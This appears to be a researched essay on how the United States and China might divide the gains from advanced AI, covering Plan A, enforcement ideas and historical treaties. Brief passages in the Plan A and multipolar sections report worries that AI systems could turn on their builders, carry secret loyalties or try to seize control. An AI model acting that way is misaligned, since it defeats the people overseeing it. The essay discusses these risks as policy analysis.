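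Forethought considers AI systems that would retaliate automatically. This would make some threats more believable, because a government may be unwilling to carry out a punishment that also hurts its own country once the damage is done. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was a crude version, designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the leadership was dead. An AI system could match its response to the size of the violation. Each country could also let an AI system damage that country's own assets if the country broke the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives the example of a switch that would cut power to important military data centres after an American first strike.

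The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar mechanism. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. That procedure gave governments time to correct an error. A faster AI system would be harder to evade, but a false alarm could cause a disaster before anyone intervened.

All these devices require trust in a machine instead of a government. China would have to know what the American system would do, that nobody could secretly change it, and that the United States had no other forces outside the system's control. Forethought acknowledges that these things could be as hard to verify as the original promise.

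### A shared enforcer or a shared laboratory

Forethought describes an impartial military force, run by AI systems, that would defend the terms of a division against either side. The two countries could build it together, so that neither had to rely on the other's machines. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have used it for their own ends. Forethought thinks AI could change this, because the two countries could design the controlling systems jointly and perhaps make them tamper-proof.

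If military strength simply adds up, the enforcer would need more strength than the difference between the two countries, not more than their total, because it could join the weaker country to defeat the stronger one. If the two were equally strong, even a small enforcer could be enough. If the United States had 88% of their combined strength and China 12%, the enforcer would need more than 43% of all military power, including its own. An unequal division is therefore much harder to police this way, and both governments would have to hand over enormous force to a system they could no longer overrule.

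A hidden flaw in the enforcer would be worse than a flaw in one country's AI, because both countries would have given up the means to resist it. Less drastically, they could merge particular functions and become dependent on each other, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy. But this is slow, and a country that expects an intelligence explosion within a few years may not have time for it.

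Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments end the race by merging two of their leading AI companies into a joint laboratory and making it the best in the world. They consider a ban on advanced AI unrealistic because it would mean giving up cures and economic growth as well as weapons. A promise to share models would not be credible, since either country could keep a better one secret.

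Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory, which would recruit the best researchers from each country. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. Each country would also get about half of the inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, so that neither could run far more copies than the other.

The laboratory would remove much of the reason to race, but only if it stayed ahead of any secret project. Its researchers would take their knowledge home, and either government could use its copy of the model to speed up secret research and do some of that research on chips assigned to running models. The governments would therefore still need the inspections described above, though the laboratory would make cheating harder by employing many of the people a secret project would need.

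The equal split also fits poorly with bargaining by relative power. The United States already has far more computing power than China, and its government would have little reason to accept half unless it greatly feared losing the race. The laboratory could still give both countries the same model under a 70:30 split. China would then have to decide whether equal quality made up for running fewer than half as many copies as the United States.

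### Enforcing claims in space

A division of the stars would have to last much longer and hold across distances that make retaliation useless. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an agreement between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy. If one cheats, the other learns of it about two million years later. Even a government that discounted the future by one part in 100,000 a year would give almost no weight to a punishment that far in the future. People in neighbouring galaxies might also prefer to use their resources to strengthen their own defences rather than to punish an aggressor.

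Defence may be easy enough that settled stars are safe from conquest. But colonies could still race to claim unsettled ones, wasting resources on more and faster probes. Some colony might also discover a way to destroy everything around it. If there were a billion colonies and each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming dangerous, about 1,000 would.

Forethought therefore suggests that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. This "nightwatchman" would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor large industrial sites and new AI systems, and would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. If the United States and China had divided the stars between them, it could stop each side's colonies from taking the other's share. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and accept new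 rules from an authorised source.

The rules would be very hard to change once the probes had left. Rules that were too broad could prevent moral and social progress for millions of years, while someone would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. The authority to issue updates would be worth fighting over, and requiring both governments to agree to every change would give each a permanent veto.

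A flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could be catastrophic. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty, and a single rogue colony might be enough to cause a disaster. If every colony used the same design, and it had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 1% chance that all of them were at risk. With ten independent designs, each with the same 1% chance, it would be extremely unlikely that all were flawed, but there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one was.

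The surveillance would also be extensive, and Forethought says no present government should have such power. It would probably oppose the whole idea unless engineers could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the agreed rules. The two countries would need that guarantee before the first probe left, because a colony founded without a nightwatchman could be beyond anyone's control. Until they had it, the division of the stars would depend on promises and threats, like the rest of the deal.

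## Dividing by power compared with other rules

The United States and China would have alternatives to dividing the gains from AI by relative power. They could each take half, set shares by population, divide a small part now and the rest later, or build one AI together to serve values they had agreed on.

A rule that ignores power still has to give the stronger side enough to keep it from racing. The table shows when some simple rules would give it enough, using the earlier example in which the winner of the race gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. The population shares assume about 340 million Americans and 1.4 billion Chinese in a world of 8.2 billion people. The last two columns show the United States' odds of winning at which both governments would prefer the rule to racing.

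| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | Both agree (logarithmic utility) | Both agree (square-root utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative power, at 70% American odds | 69% | 31% | 0% | at any odds, as the shares adjust | at any odds, as the shares adjust |
| Equal halves | 50% | 50% | 0% | 8% to 92% | 30% to 70% |
| Population of the two countries | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% to 83% | 11% to 44% |
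| Population of the world | 4% | 17% | 79% | 19% to 65% | never |

Both governments would accept an equal split over a wide range of odds of winning a war, but the stronger side might regret the deal later. In Powell's model, if the United States' losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the value of everything being divided, it would rather fight than keep half whenever its chance of winning is above 60%. An equal split therefore needs stronger enforcement than a split based on relative power.

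Under a population rule, third countries would do best if the whole world took part, and India would get slightly more than China. If only the two powers took part, China would get four times as much as the United States. Washington would accept either version only if it was very afraid of losing.

The space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, mentions allocating resources in stages, with a tenth handed out at once, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and the rest later. If the two countries split the first tenth equally and raced for the rest at even odds, the deal would be worth 2,179 units to each, compared with 100 for racing for everything. A strong country gives up little at first, and a country such as India could grow before the later rounds. But each later round would give everyone a new reason to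 compete for power.

If the United States and China jointly designed an AI, everyone would live with the same result instead of each country getting a share. Under one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as far as their wishes agree. A strong country and its rival might both accept this if each expected careful thought to support its own values.

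The two governments would still have to decide whose wishes count. If everyone's wishes counted equally, Americans would have 4% of the weight, so Washington might demand more and reopen the bargaining. Both governments would also have to trust the AI. In an AI Futures Project scenario, a jointly made AI enforces a treaty. One reader objects that the American government would never destroy its own most powerful system, but would classify it and keep it as a weapon.

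### The cost of letting shares follow power

If each side's share depends on its power, each has a reason to spend money on becoming more powerful. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division may spend the intelligence explosion competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce the risks.

In the simplest model of such a contest, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's share equals its fraction of total spending. If the prize is worth 1, the United States spends a and China spends b, the United States ends up with

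a/(a + b) − a

If the United States spends a and China spends b, both measured as fractions of the prize, the American share is a/(a + b). A little more American spending raises that share at a rate of b/(a + b)², and is worthwhile as long as the rate is above 1. If the two sides are equal, a = b and the rate is 1/(4a), which equals 1 when a is a quarter. So each side spends a quarter of the prize to get half of it, and half the prize is wasted, because they would have had the same shares if neither had spent anything.

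The contest also gives the stronger side a reason to accept a smaller share than its power would win. If the United States could build power at a third of China's cost, it would win 75% of the prize, but each side would spend the equivalent of about 19% of the prize competing for it. That would leave the United States with 56% and China with 6%, so the United States would do better with a guaranteed 60% without a contest.

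Waste increases when small differences in strength matter more. If shares depended on the square of spending, two equal sides would each spend half the prize and have nothing left. Waste also increases with the number of rivals. Four equal powers would waste three-quarters of the prize even if shares were only proportional to spending.

Real governments could not spend this much. In the model, each spends 2,500 units, but in Forethought's example each owns only 10 today, so each would spend everything it had. Together they would spend both of their present economies, which is only 0.2% of the prize. The harm would come mainly from what they neglected in the meantime, including safety. Some of the spending would be useful anyway, since a data centre built to gain bargaining power can also be used for medical research.

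As a compromise, the two countries could fix four-fifths of the division in advance and let power decide the remaining fifth. This would remove most of the incentive to build up strength and cut the waste from half of the prize to a tenth. They would have to fix those shares soon, because each would keep building up its strength until they signed.

### How Plan A divides things

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, uses different rules to divide different things. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

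The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace nearly all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies keep training AI, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

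The plan also bars any country's economy from more than doubling in a year, because equal rules for AI would not keep the two countries equal. If the two economies started at the same size, and the American one grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though users' conversations with deployed models could stay private. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that this openness would help safety research and make it harder to give an AI secret loyalties. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo considers a benefit. In effect, the United States would give away its lead in AI models but keep its larger stock of chips.

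Kokotajlo's main argument for why Washington might agree is that AI endangers its owner far more than nuclear weapons do. Under current conditions, Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on the people who built them. A president could also use superintelligence to end American democracy, which would give many Americans their own reasons to want a deal. These arguments depend on American leaders seeing the danger, and the threat to democracy would not persuade a president who hoped to use AI to stay in power.

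To back the agreement, each side threatens to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began if it collapses. Kokotajlo says that if those data centres survived, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. To make the threat credible, the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, within the other side's reach. But destroying them would not restore the American lead, because nobody could take back the published research.

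The threat to data centres would also shift bargaining power toward the country whose economy depended less on AI. In the simple bargaining model, with an American chance of winning of 0.7 and costs of conflict of 0.1 for the United States and 0.2 for China, Nash's rule gives the United States a share of 0.75. If the loss of data centres raised those costs to 0.4 for the United States and 0.3 for China, the American share would fall to 0.65.

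### The criticism that it is force without a procedure

In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. In general, the countries ban training practices that a majority of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

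*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that dividing influence by relative power is only a well-informed use of force. Agreements normally narrow the range of outcomes that power can dictate. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, for example, is meant to produce different results from those the balance of power would bring. Under Plan A, a failed negotiation could end in the destruction of both countries' data centres. The essay asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and governments would want to know what happens before the data centres are destroyed.

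According to the essay, the gap is probably not an accident, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. The threat is also less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles, but the evidence that an AI project is dangerous might be a disputed expert judgement. And if China needed AI chips less than the United States did, it might destroy both sides' data centres just to come out ahead.

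Kokotajlo replied that the plan's authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. Kokotajlo thought research transparency and the mutual threat would be a large improvement on today's situation, even if governments had to work things out case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments reluctant to sign.

Both could be right, since the reply compares the plan with a race and the critic asks whether anyone would sign it. A default rule would fill part of the gap. If nobody could use a disputed method until both governments approved it, each would have an equal veto regardless of its power. That would favour caution, but the country that was behind could also use its veto to hold back the leader. If companies could use a method until both governments banned it, the less cautious government would decide.

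Leaders would also have limited time for such disputes, so small violations could easily accumulate. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines a president having to confront other leaders over a slight rise in one safety score during a war in the Middle East. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War. That would spare the leaders many calls, but it doesn't determine who prevails when the officials disagree.

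### Could both capitals accept the same terms?

As Friedman objects, Washington would find Plan A's concessions to China hard to accept, while terms that preserved a decisive American lead would repel Beijing. Every bargain involves this conflict to some degree, but it rules out a deal only if the two sides' minimum demands add up to more than there is to divide.

*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an argument that there may be no division both countries would accept. China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a treaty that enshrines American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If China demanded half and the United States 55%, their demands would add up to more than 100%.

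Mowshowitz agrees that finding terms both countries would accept will be difficult at best, but would personally be happy to trade away half of the future. The gains from a deal would be very large, and Mowshowitz points out that lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments also looked impossible before the Covid-19 pandemic. The two countries could also trade across issues. For instance, Plan A adjusts their shares of robots so that each could lead in something.

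China's leaders may not want what would be good for China. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says the plan would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi's inner circle, who would decide whether to sign. Someone replied that those leaders could lose power or even be killed if the United States won the race. That risk would persuade them to sign only if they expected to lose the race.

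Friedman notes that even the people who proposed the plan individually give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and outside arbitration. Such an agreement would be easier to sign, but it wouldn't protect the loser of an AI race, because it wouldn't settle how future resources are divided.

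### Permanent control by an autocracy

If a division lasted, the Chinese Communist Party or its successors could govern a large part of the future forever, including people not yet born. This is a serious moral objection to any deal that gives China a secure share, but how strong it is depends on the rule used to divide influence.

If the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race, China gets everything 30% of the time, while Nash's rule guarantees it 31%. The average share under Chinese control is therefore almost the same. Someone who mainly fears a dictatorship over everything should prefer the deal, while someone who cannot accept a lasting dictatorship anywhere should prefer the race. The objection counts most against rules that ignore power, because an equal split would raise China's average share from 30% to 50%, and a division by the two countries' populations would raise it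 to 80%.

This comparison assumes that the United States would keep its territory free if it won. Forethought warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. If that is likely, a race looks worse as a way to avoid dictatorship.

The two governments could also set limits on what either may do within its share. Plan A's epilogue forbids slavery and torture. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, defenders of the plan suggest adding a right to leave, and critics reply that such rules would prevent only some of the harm and are hard to define. According to the supplement, advanced AI might need to work out the rules' exact limits.

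Defenders also doubt that any creed would survive unchanged for thousands of years. But the computer engineer Wei Dai points out that people could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful to a belief, and that others might do the same to prove their loyalty. A government could also force this on a whole population. A right to leave would therefore be very important, and Beijing would probably demand something valuable in return, because the right would limit the Party's control over its citizens.

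### Countries that have no say

Dividing influence between only the two powers would leave out 79% of the world's people. Under Plan A, other countries become what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The post describes this arrangement as a nice gesture, not a necessity, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

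Friedman disagrees, because the countries that supply the chip industry have leverage too. Canada and Mongolia would also have a say in whether they host vulnerable data centres for a rival power. These countries could probably demand better terms in the agreement. Most poorer countries have no such leverage, so a division by relative power would give them little.

Exclusion could also be dangerous. One participant in the discussion with the AI Futures Project imagines small countries responding to permanent exclusion by building biological weapons and threatening the whole planet. The scenario is speculative, but it fits the logic of bargaining, since a country with nothing to offer can still gain influence by threatening harm if it is excluded.

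The United States and China might lose little by including everyone. If each gave up a tenth of its share, its loss under logarithmic utility would equal that from a 1.1-percentage-point drop in its odds of winning the race. A government that valued every unit equally would count it as a 10% loss.

Other countries could also organise before the two powers reach a deal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that "bridge powers" form a partnership before a two-power structure consolidates, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as partial precedents. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives a reason to start early: if a private company built AGI first, its government would probably take over hastily and without other countries.

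### Permanent inequality

An equal split between the two countries would be unequal between their people. If the United States and China each took half, the average American would have about four times as much as the average Chinese person. At 69% to 31% in the United States' favor, the ratio would be about nine to one, and at 88% to 12% it would be 30 to one. A permanent agreement would preserve these ratios for as long as the countries' relative populations stayed the same.

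Plan A's epilogue instead gives each person a claim to about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. People can sell their claims, and the epilogue predicts that the rich will end up with much more. If lifespan grows roughly in proportion to resources, someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The prospect of such gains would also encourage people to get rich by any means before AGI arrives.

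Even the poorest people would be extremely rich by today's standards. This weakens the objection but does not remove it if the extra wealth buys life. A participant in the discussion with the AI Futures Project doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy most people's claims. Governments could also forbid people to sell their claims, or leave most resources unallocated for now.

*On Owning Galaxies* questions whether today's property rights would survive superintelligence. If they didn't, a claim to a galaxy would be worth only as much as its owner's ability to defend it, and the division could be far more unequal than the one in the epilogue.

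### Two systems or one

The best moral argument for dividing influence is that two independent systems may be safer than one. Forethought argues that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave people nowhere to escape. People who are unsure which values are right should also hesitate to commit the whole future to one set.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly concludes, though very tentatively, that merging Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Two Western projects under the same laws are a much weaker safeguard against this than two rival states, but they are less likely to fight each other.

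*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the main arguments against multipolar AI. Several powerful AI projects could keep trying to seize control, or get stuck in a bad situation that none could escape on its own. Some people also want the United States to use its lead while it lasts to secure Enlightenment values worldwide. The essay describes the dangers of a single winner as substantial and less explored.

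The choice between giving one system all the control and dividing it between two depends on whether it is more important to prevent tyranny everywhere or to prevent any tyranny at all. Suppose each system has a 30% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If one system controls everything, there is a 30% chance that nobody is free. If two independent systems control half each, that chance falls to 9%, but the chance that at least one is a tyranny rises to 51%. On average, 30% of the resources are under tyranny in both cases.

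Two systems are therefore better only if a half-free future is worth more than half as much as a fully free one. That could be true if people can move to the free half, or if its example puts pressure on the other half. If the half-free future were worth 80% as much, two systems would be better as long as the risk of a war that destroyed everything stayed below about 15%. If it were worth exactly half as much, any such risk would make one system better.

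However, the two systems may not succeed or fail independently. If AI made workers and soldiers unnecessary in both countries, both governments could lose the same reason to treat their citizens well, and having two systems would offer less protection than expected from these figures.

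## Earlier agreements that divided arms or territory

Rival powers have divided ships, oceans and spheres of influence before, and four of their agreements offer a rough test of the bargaining models. Four famous cases cannot prove much, but their terms are on record, and so is what each government did after the balance of power changed.

### Tordesillas: lands nobody had seen

In 1493, after Columbus's first voyage, the Pope drew a line down the Atlantic 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, and granted Spain the lands beyond it. Portugal objected, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas of June 1494 the two crowns moved the line 270 leagues further west. Neither crown could dictate terms to the other. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Portugal had the stronger navy, while Spain had the prospect of riches in the Americas.

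Spain and Portugal were largely guessing at what they had won in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas. The new line gave Portugal a claim to Brazil, as the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* notes, but the first recorded Portuguese landing there was in 1500. The Portuguese also overlooked a risk. The Habele Institute points out that if the line continued around the globe, moving it could harm Portugal's future discoveries on the Asian side. After a Spanish expedition reached the Spice Islands in 1521, both countries claimed them. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to drop its claim, although modern measurements show that the islands were on the Portuguese side.

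A treaty that divided space by region would carry the same risk. Still, Spain and Portugal settled their dispute over the Spice Islands with money, as two sides do in the models when they cannot easily split something.

The treaty had almost no means of enforcement. It did not specify how to identify the meridian, according to Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, and sailors could not reliably measure longitude at sea until the eighteenth century. Spain and Portugal probably respected the division because each had more than enough to do in its own half. After Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line in Brazil, the two countries replaced it in 1750 with borders based largely on who occupied the land.

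Countries outside the deal between Spain and Portugal never accepted it. The king of France asked to see the clause in "Adam's will" that excluded him, and France, England and the Netherlands took large parts of the Americas once they had the ships. The people who already lived there had no say in the deal.

### Washington: battleships at 5:5:3

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had planned more battleships than they wanted to pay for. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV (text at ibiblio) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3.

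Whether these shares followed relative power depends on how one measures power. The table compares Japan with the United States, using ship and GDP figures from the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

| Measure | Japan as a percentage of the United States | Japan's share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 18% | 15% |
| Capital ships before the talks | 55% | 35% |
| Treaty limit | 60% | 37.5% |
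| What Japan's navy wanted | 70% | 41% |

Japan's share was close to what the size of its existing fleet would suggest, and more than twice what the size of its economy would suggest. In an unlimited race, the United States could eventually have built about five times as many ships as Japan. But Congress was reluctant to pay even for the ships already under construction, so the United States would probably have done much worse without an agreement than the size of its economy implied. The same could apply to computing power, since a large American advantage in chips improves Washington's terms only if Beijing expects Washington to use it.

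Two Japanese admirals drew opposite conclusions from American industrial strength. Katō Kanji, the president of the Naval Staff College, thought war was inevitable and wanted Japan to prepare for it as fully as possible. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, saw that a treaty would make the Americans reduce their fleet too. The Americans were secretly reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so they knew Japan would accept 60% if it had to, and they held out for that figure. In the models, a side that knows the other's minimum can demand nearly everything above it without risking a breakdown.

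In return, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the United States gave up its right to fortify Guam, which it had planned to turn into a forward naval base. Without that base, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from home, so Japan was considerably more secure than having 60% as many ships would suggest.

Battleships were awkward to divide because a single one could use up a tenth of Japan's allowance. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, when Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, the Americans completed two more battleships and the British got permission to build two new ones to restore the balance. The concession put five modern battleships into the three fleets, though the navies also scrapped more of their older ships.

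The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but navies could count each other's battleships fairly easily, so competition moved to ships outside the limits. For example, aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the totals, and Japan designed one to fit this exemption before a 1930 treaty ended it.

In 1934 Japan demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain. When they refused, it gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty ended in December 1936. Powell's model, in which a state is dissatisfied when its share falls short of its power, does not explain this well. Japan's share of the two countries' ships was much larger than its share of their economic strength, so the United States should have been the dissatisfied side. The better explanation is that naval officers who considered the ratio humiliating and unsafe had gained control of Japan's naval policy.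 Japan's experience gives some support to people who doubt that Beijing would accept second place for long, although Japan accepted it for more than a decade.

The other powers had planned for Japan's refusal. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the 1936 replacement treaty, whose preamble names the United States, France and Britain but not Japan. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches. Under a clause that appears in the National Library of New Zealand's copy, the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not agreed to 14 by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose without new negotiations.

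Leaving the treaty did not make Japan safer. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%, and Japanese leaders could see that the Americans would soon outbuild them. That prospect and an American oil embargo help explain why Japan attacked in December 1941. The attack resembles the preventive war in the two-period model, with Japan as the declining side.

### The percentages agreement: influence written as numbers

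On 9 October 1944, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin divided influence over five countries in a few minutes. In the International Churchill Society's account, Churchill wrote percentages on half a sheet of paper and Stalin ticked it. They had deliberately excluded President Roosevelt's representative. The table compares the Soviet shares, listed in CVCE's *The division of Europe, according to Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin (1944)*, with what followed.

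| Country | Soviet share on the note | Main force there in late 1944 | Government at the end of 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | Soviet army | Communist, allied with Moscow |
| Bulgaria | 75% | Soviet army | Communist, allied with Moscow |
| Hungary | 50% | Soviet army advancing | Communist, allied with Moscow |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | Local communist partisans | Communist, but outside the Soviet bloc |
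| Greece | 10% | British army | Anti-communist, fighting a civil war |

The position of the armies predicts these outcomes better than the percentages do. Nobody had defined what 10% of the influence over Romania would mean, and Britain had no institution through which to exercise it. The Soviet army already occupied the country, and Hi-story Lessons' *The Moscow Percentages Agreement* describes how local communists then imposed a Stalinist system. In Hungary, Soviet negotiators raised their share from 50% to 80% within days, and Moscow eventually controlled the government completely.

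The agreement may still have affected Greece. When communist forces fought the provisional government there in December 1944, Stalin kept to the deal, according to the International Churchill Society. But he might have stayed out without any agreement, because Britain had troops in Greece and he had more urgent business elsewhere. The list did not include Poland, which the Soviet army already effectively occupied, and Churchill accepted that little could be done for it.

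Churchill's percentages followed relative power quite closely, as the theory predicts, but that did not make them binding. Control of a government is hard to split, so the side with soldiers in a country could turn a 50% or 90% share into full control. The figures are better read as rough odds of which side would end up in control than as shares either side could hold.

### Antarctica: a division put on hold

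By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired warning shots over a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were far stronger than any of the seven, had made no claims but reserved the right to make them.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in December 1959, left open who owns Antarctica. It bars new claims, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens an existing one. This removed much of the incentive to build bases just to gain a larger share of the continent. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Each voting member can send observers to any station at any time to check compliance. The treaty sets no penalties for violations.

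The balance of power has changed a great deal since the Antarctic Treaty was signed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China joined the treaty in 1983, gained a vote two years later and has since built five stations. Neither change led to a renegotiation. Since 1991 any voting member has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, but none has done so. The members also agreed in 1991 to ban mining, and any of them can ask for a review of that ban from 2048.

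This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a review date will make countries compete for influence. Some countries did manoeuvre beforehand. A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty after the original members gets a vote only if it does substantial research in Antarctica, and Brazil, India and China all qualified between 1983 and 1985, while the members were discussing rules for mining. But a research station is a cheap and harmless way to gain influence.

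Antarctica is the most successful of the four cases but also the weakest test. Nobody has yet found a way to make much money from its minerals, so no government has had a strong reason to break the treaty. Its success suggests that countries can agree to leave resources unclaimed while they are nearly worthless. It gives little evidence of what countries would do if the resources became worth fighting over, as those in space might after an intelligence explosion.

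### Do states fight more when shares and power diverge?

Powell argues that war is most likely when the distribution of benefits differs from the distribution of power. If he is right, the pattern should appear in large datasets as well as in single cases, but both distributions are hard to measure.

Reed, Clark, Nordstrom and Hwang tested the argument in 2008. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard measure of relative military power predicted the winners of disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a much better measure from the same data and repeated the 2008 analysis. They found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had far more power, contrary to the original conclusions. Powell's model predicts this, but it is uncomfortable that the result changed with the measure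 of power.

Herrera and colleagues studied 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measured military power by each country's share of the pair's troops and political power by its share of the pair's GDP. The mismatch is the difference between the two shares. Without other controls, going from no mismatch to the largest possible one multiplies the odds of a new conflict in a given year by about 8.9. With three different sets of controls, the figure ranges from 8.0 to 12.0.

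A complete mismatch would mean that one country had all the troops and the other all the wealth, so smaller gaps matter more in practice. Their estimates without controls imply these yearly risks:

| Difference between troop share and GDP share | Chance of a new conflict in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 13% |

"Conflict" here includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. Herrera and colleagues present the results only as correlations. The danger of conflict may cause the mismatch, since a country that expects a fight may recruit more soldiers than its economy would normally support. GDP is also a rough measure of what a country gains from existing borders and institutions.

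Research on civil wars has better data. In *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023) studied ethnic groups in 44 countries in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012. They trained a model on past conflicts to estimate each group's chance of defeating its government, and compared this with the group's political power. Among groups in the same country and year, those with a large gap between the two were about five percentage points more likely to be fighting the government. The average rate was 11.4%, and the relative increase was roughly 30% to 50%, depending on the statistical specification.

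The result holds when Morelli and colleagues compare the same group at different times, which rules out many other explanations. It does not prove that mismatch causes war, because a group may arm itself in order to rebel, or become stronger by fighting. The researchers give evidence that these effects are not important in their data. The percentages should not be applied to the United States and China, because two nuclear powers differ in too many ways from a government and a rebel group.

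Morelli and colleagues found that a small increase in a small mismatch did not affect the risk of civil war, while a further increase in a large one raised the risk more than proportionally. Their explanation is that a group has no reason to rebel if it would lose more in the war than the gap is worth. In Powell's numerical example, by contrast, the first small gap adds the most risk, because some states there would lose almost nothing by fighting. If the civil war pattern applied to great powers, a deal between Washington and Beijing would have to prevent large gaps but would not have to track every change in relative power.

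Governments can close a gap between a group's power and its share by changing either or both. Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement of 1998 combined disarmament with access to political power and public jobs. In Angola, the rebel group UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost a winner-take-all election the next year and returned to war. Morelli and colleagues conclude that dividing political power without regard to military power is not enough.

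### What would be different with AI

Numerical ratios are the easiest feature to copy. The United States and China could write limits of 5:3 for AI chips as easily as for battleships, and with less haggling, because a single chip is a negligible part of either side's total. But a cap on chips would encourage both countries to put more effort into algorithms or robots, just as competition moved elsewhere in the 1920s.

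Antarctic-style inspections would be harder to accept at data centres, which hold far more secrets than research stations. Inspectors would also find it harder to know what to look for. Battleships were visible in shipyards, but Japan still hid the size of its largest guns until after the Second World War, and a count of chips would leave out much more than a count of ships did.

A more serious difference is that AI could leave less time to respond when a country withdraws from an agreement. Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its first new battleship did not enter service until 1941, seven years after the notice, so other countries had time to respond. If AI made research ten times faster, two years of progress would take about ten weeks, and a notice period copied from the Washington treaty would give the other side far less protection.

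Japan also could not defeat the United States and Britain immediately by breaking the naval limits, so they could respond by building more ships of their own. If AI gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, the other would have no such chance to respond. Its agreed share of influence would then be about as secure as Britain's half share in Hungary, which came under Soviet control.

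## What Washington and Beijing have negotiated so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The American side also said the two countries had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has published any text that divides long-term influence, whether as shares of computing power, income from AI, military capability or resources in space. They also have not agreed to limit the AI that either country may build.

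### Talks before 2026

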